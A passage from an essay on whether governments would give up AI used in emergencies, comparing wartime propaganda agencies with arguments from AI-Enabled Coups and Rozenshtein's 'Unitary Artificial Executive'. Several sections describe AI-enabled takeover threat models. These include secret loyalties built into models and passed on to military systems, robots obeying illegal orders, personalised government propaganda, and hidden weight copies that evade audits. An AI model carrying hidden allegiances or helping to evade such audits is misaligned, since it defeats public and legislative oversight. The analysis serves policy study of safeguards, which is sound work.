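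Political support for limits on AI is broader than hostility to the Ministry of Information was. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored Sobel's amendment. But most of these people objected to the government's treatment of a company or to the dangers of AI, and the next emergency might give them reasons to want the government to have AI.

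### Loyal systems and the "unitary artificial executive"

The most extreme opposing argument comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI became better than human experts, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force because the leader would no longer need the people taking part. The leader could even replace the supporters who helped in the takeover, and might stay in power indefinitely.

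According to the paper, people are likely to press for AI systems that follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces, so AI may not be slavishly loyal from the start. But leaders have their own reasons to want loyal systems, and a crisis can rush the decision. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots follow illegal orders in some cases.

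The paper also describes the risk of secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached military systems. A government might then believe it had given up a system, or brought it under control, when somebody else still controlled it. Applying the paper's argument to the end of an emergency is an inference.

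Davidson and his colleagues mainly discuss people who seize power illegally. Truman and Attlee, who had no such ambition, could have closed down an obedient AI system as easily as they did the wartime agencies, and probably faster, since there would have been no staff to find new jobs for. The argument is more relevant to a government like France's in the 1960s, which wanted to keep its influence over television and would not have faced the journalists' strike of 1968 if software had been writing the news.

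In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture published by the Institute for Law and AI, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that presidents could gain much more power without a coup or AI that is better than human experts, using tools that already exist and powers that courts already accept. The title refers to the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president must control the whole executive branch. In practice, no president could supervise nearly three million employees, but Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove that limit. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every memo and recommendation agrees with the president's wishes.

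Obedient AI would remove the resistance from other departments that helped keep the wartime agencies weak. Rozenshtein thinks such resistance may protect people against tyranny, although officials usually treat it as a fault. He does not discuss the wartime agencies, but they are reasonable examples of his point.

He argues that the short duration of emergencies did more than courts to limit presidents' powers. AI could make the danger permanent, because foreign enemies could use it to find and attack weak points at any time. He imagines a cyberattack on the power grid, after which the president orders AI to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes within 48 hours, but the monitoring "never gets dismantled" and becomes the starting point for the next emergency.

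Rozenshtein describes a kind of ratchet, in which powers adopted in an emergency are kept afterward. He does not supply the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule demanded of such arguments, but a monitoring system that costs little to run and might catch the next attack would be easy to leave on. His example is hypothetical, however, and it is too strong to say that such powers would never be given up. American censorship of mail and cables stopped within days of Japan's surrender. Continuing it would have meant paying thousands of people to read other people's messages in peacetime. An AI system would remove most of that expense, but the public would still dislike the practice.

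### What would happen to the causes of closure

Victory, control of money, hostile legislators and newspapers, and staff with other careers all helped close the wartime agencies. Neither Davidson and his colleagues nor Rozenshtein set out to test these causes, so applying their arguments to each one requires some inference.

Budget cuts would probably be a weaker check on AI. Congress's 1943 budget cut hurt the Office of War Information because offices, pamphlets and writers were expensive. Rozenshtein expects AI to produce each additional message at almost no cost. If he is right, the same cut might barely affect an automated publicity office. A legislature could still refuse to fund the underlying contracts, which are large. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025 alone. But the same general-purpose system might both answer taxpayers' questions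 and write propaganda, and legislators could not defund one use without stopping the other.

Congress's other limit of 1943, the ban on pamphlets for the American public, would work better on AI because a ban on a particular use does not depend on how much the work costs. But somebody has to check whether officials are obeying it.

Higgs blames the survival of crisis programmes partly on officials who defend their jobs. Replacing those officials with AI would remove that source of resistance, but the AI's suppliers would want to keep their contracts. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which suggests how hard a company might fight to keep a government contract.

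The staff of the wartime agencies could also object in public, as the writers who resigned from the Office of War Information in 1943 did. Obedient AI systems would not resign, and the few people running them might be the leader's closest allies. Davidson and his colleagues raise a similar worry about secret weapons research, where automation would remove workers who might otherwise blow the whistle.

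A government might also come to depend on AI for work that people used to do. Nothing important stopped when Britain ended press censorship in 1945. But if an AI system had replaced the people who ran a tax office or a supply depot, a legislature that ended its use might halt the service. Lieu's bill addresses this problem in private companies by requiring officials to consider moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A government department that had dismissed its experienced staff might have no backup except another AI system.

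There would still be hostile legislators, because parties would still compete and each could fear the other's use of AI in an election. Rozenshtein is more pessimistic. He says both parties want presidential power when they hold the office, and any president can veto a law that limits it. The 1943 cut was hard for Roosevelt to veto because it was part of an act that also funded other war agencies, and Congress could try that again.

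Finding evidence would be harder. John Taber could hold up a printed biography of Roosevelt in the House because every reader had received the same booklet. In Rozenshtein's imagined scandal of 2027, a government system sends a parent in Ohio false local crime statistics and sends a law student nearby a different story about unfair investigations. Neither would know what the other had seen. A congressman with one such message could not show that it was part of a campaign, and the parent might not know that the government had sent it. But computer systems can keep exact records of what they send, and a committee that obtained those records would know far more than Taber did.

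AI might also persuade more people than wartime propaganda did, because it could write a different message for each person, and the US Army's wartime experiments suggest that this would help. But those experiments also found that changing what people know does not necessarily change what they are willing to do. Rozenshtein therefore needs more evidence for his claim that the government could persuade people to accept its other uses of AI. His claim that the sheer volume of messages could bury other sources of news is better supported.

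An independent press could still expose misuse if someone told reporters about it. The public learned of the Pentagon's demands because Anthropic could refuse them and say so. The Pentagon complained in its records of the company's "hostile manner through the press", according to Lin's first ruling in March, which the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* quotes. A company that had already agreed to every lawful use would have less reason to speak out. If the government ran a model whose weights anyone can download, the maker might not even know. Rozenshtein gives the example of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump. In 2025 it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs, and Meta could not have refused because the model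 was freely available.

Japan's surrender removed Truman's main reason for keeping the Office of War Information. An AI emergency might start with a single incident but have no comparable event to mark its end, and this difference could matter most. Lieu's bill sets conditions for the government to order a shutdown but none for lifting the order. Sobel's amendment is better on this point because it requires a procedure for investigating the incident, fixing the problem and letting the data centre resume work. This provides a way to end each order, but it sets no end to the power to issue them.

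### Safeguards for temporary use

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless renewed, but he says this might not work because the president could veto the law or interpret it narrowly. Who has to renew the emergency matters as much as how long it lasts. Britain's yearly vote in Parliament was a stronger check than the notice an American president signs to extend an emergency.

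An expiry date on an emergency power might also not cover the use of AI, because a government can buy software without emergency powers. Rozenshtein points out that the American constitution's protection of free speech does not limit what the government itself says, so the government could run a huge propaganda campaign under ordinary law. The cases suggest a better sunset clause, though Rozenshtein does not propose it. It would set a date for officials to remove the AI system, end its access to government data and return the work to people, unless the legislature voted to keep it. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude shows that a department can write such an instruction, although it did so to punish a supplier rather than to give up a power.

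AI that follows the law rather than a person could make a sunset clause much stronger. Davidson and his colleagues want AI developers to train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Rozenshtein also suggests building legal limits into the systems. Wartime statutes could not enforce themselves, but such a system, if it worked, would stop using a power on the day the law expired, even if the president told it to continue.

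But the system would be only as restrictive as the law. Law-following AI would have helped Morrison ban the *Daily Worker*, because Regulation 2D left the decision to him. Hegseth could accept a system that refused illegal orders, since he asked for "any lawful use". Anthropic's limits did not depend on what the law allowed. Rozenshtein adds that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Lawyers also disagree about what it means, and in an emergency the system might have to rely on the government's own lawyers.

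Davidson and his colleagues also recommend sharing advanced AI with several independent groups, so that no small group controls it alone. They say armed forces should buy from more than one supplier, and no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules could keep a temporary power out of one person's hands, but they would not set a date for giving it up. Roosevelt gave publicity and censorship to separate agencies, but the two still worked together to influence Hollywood.

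Shared access could help more if it included the people who decide whether an emergency should continue. A legislature with its own AI experts and systems could check the executive's claims about a threat. For a related reason, Rozenshtein wants Congress to restore its former Office of Technology Assessment, a body of expert advisers. But he warns that members may understand AI well and still defer to the president.

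Legislators could learn from outside audits what a system had done and whether officials had stopped using it. Davidson and his colleagues propose that auditors examine a model, its training data and its training code for signs of secret loyalty, though they admit that such loyalties could be very hard to detect. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general with technical staff and access to classified systems, but he fears that the agencies might win the inspector over. A bipartisan group of six House members has proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Those auditors would be independent of the companies but not fully independent of the government.

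Auditors would also struggle to confirm that a government had given up the ability to use obedient AI again. They could check that a department had switched a system off, but not that nobody had kept a copy of the model's weights elsewhere. A copy would be cheaper to keep and easier to hide than the staff and rooms the government once held ready for wartime censorship. Auditors might do better to watch the large computers needed to run the model for a whole country, since these are harder to hide than a file.

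Davidson and his colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They think some would be harder to remove, including limits that a company builds into its product and can enforce itself. In 2026 the Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop such limits on Claude, so it began replacing Claude. It had already told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI suppliers.
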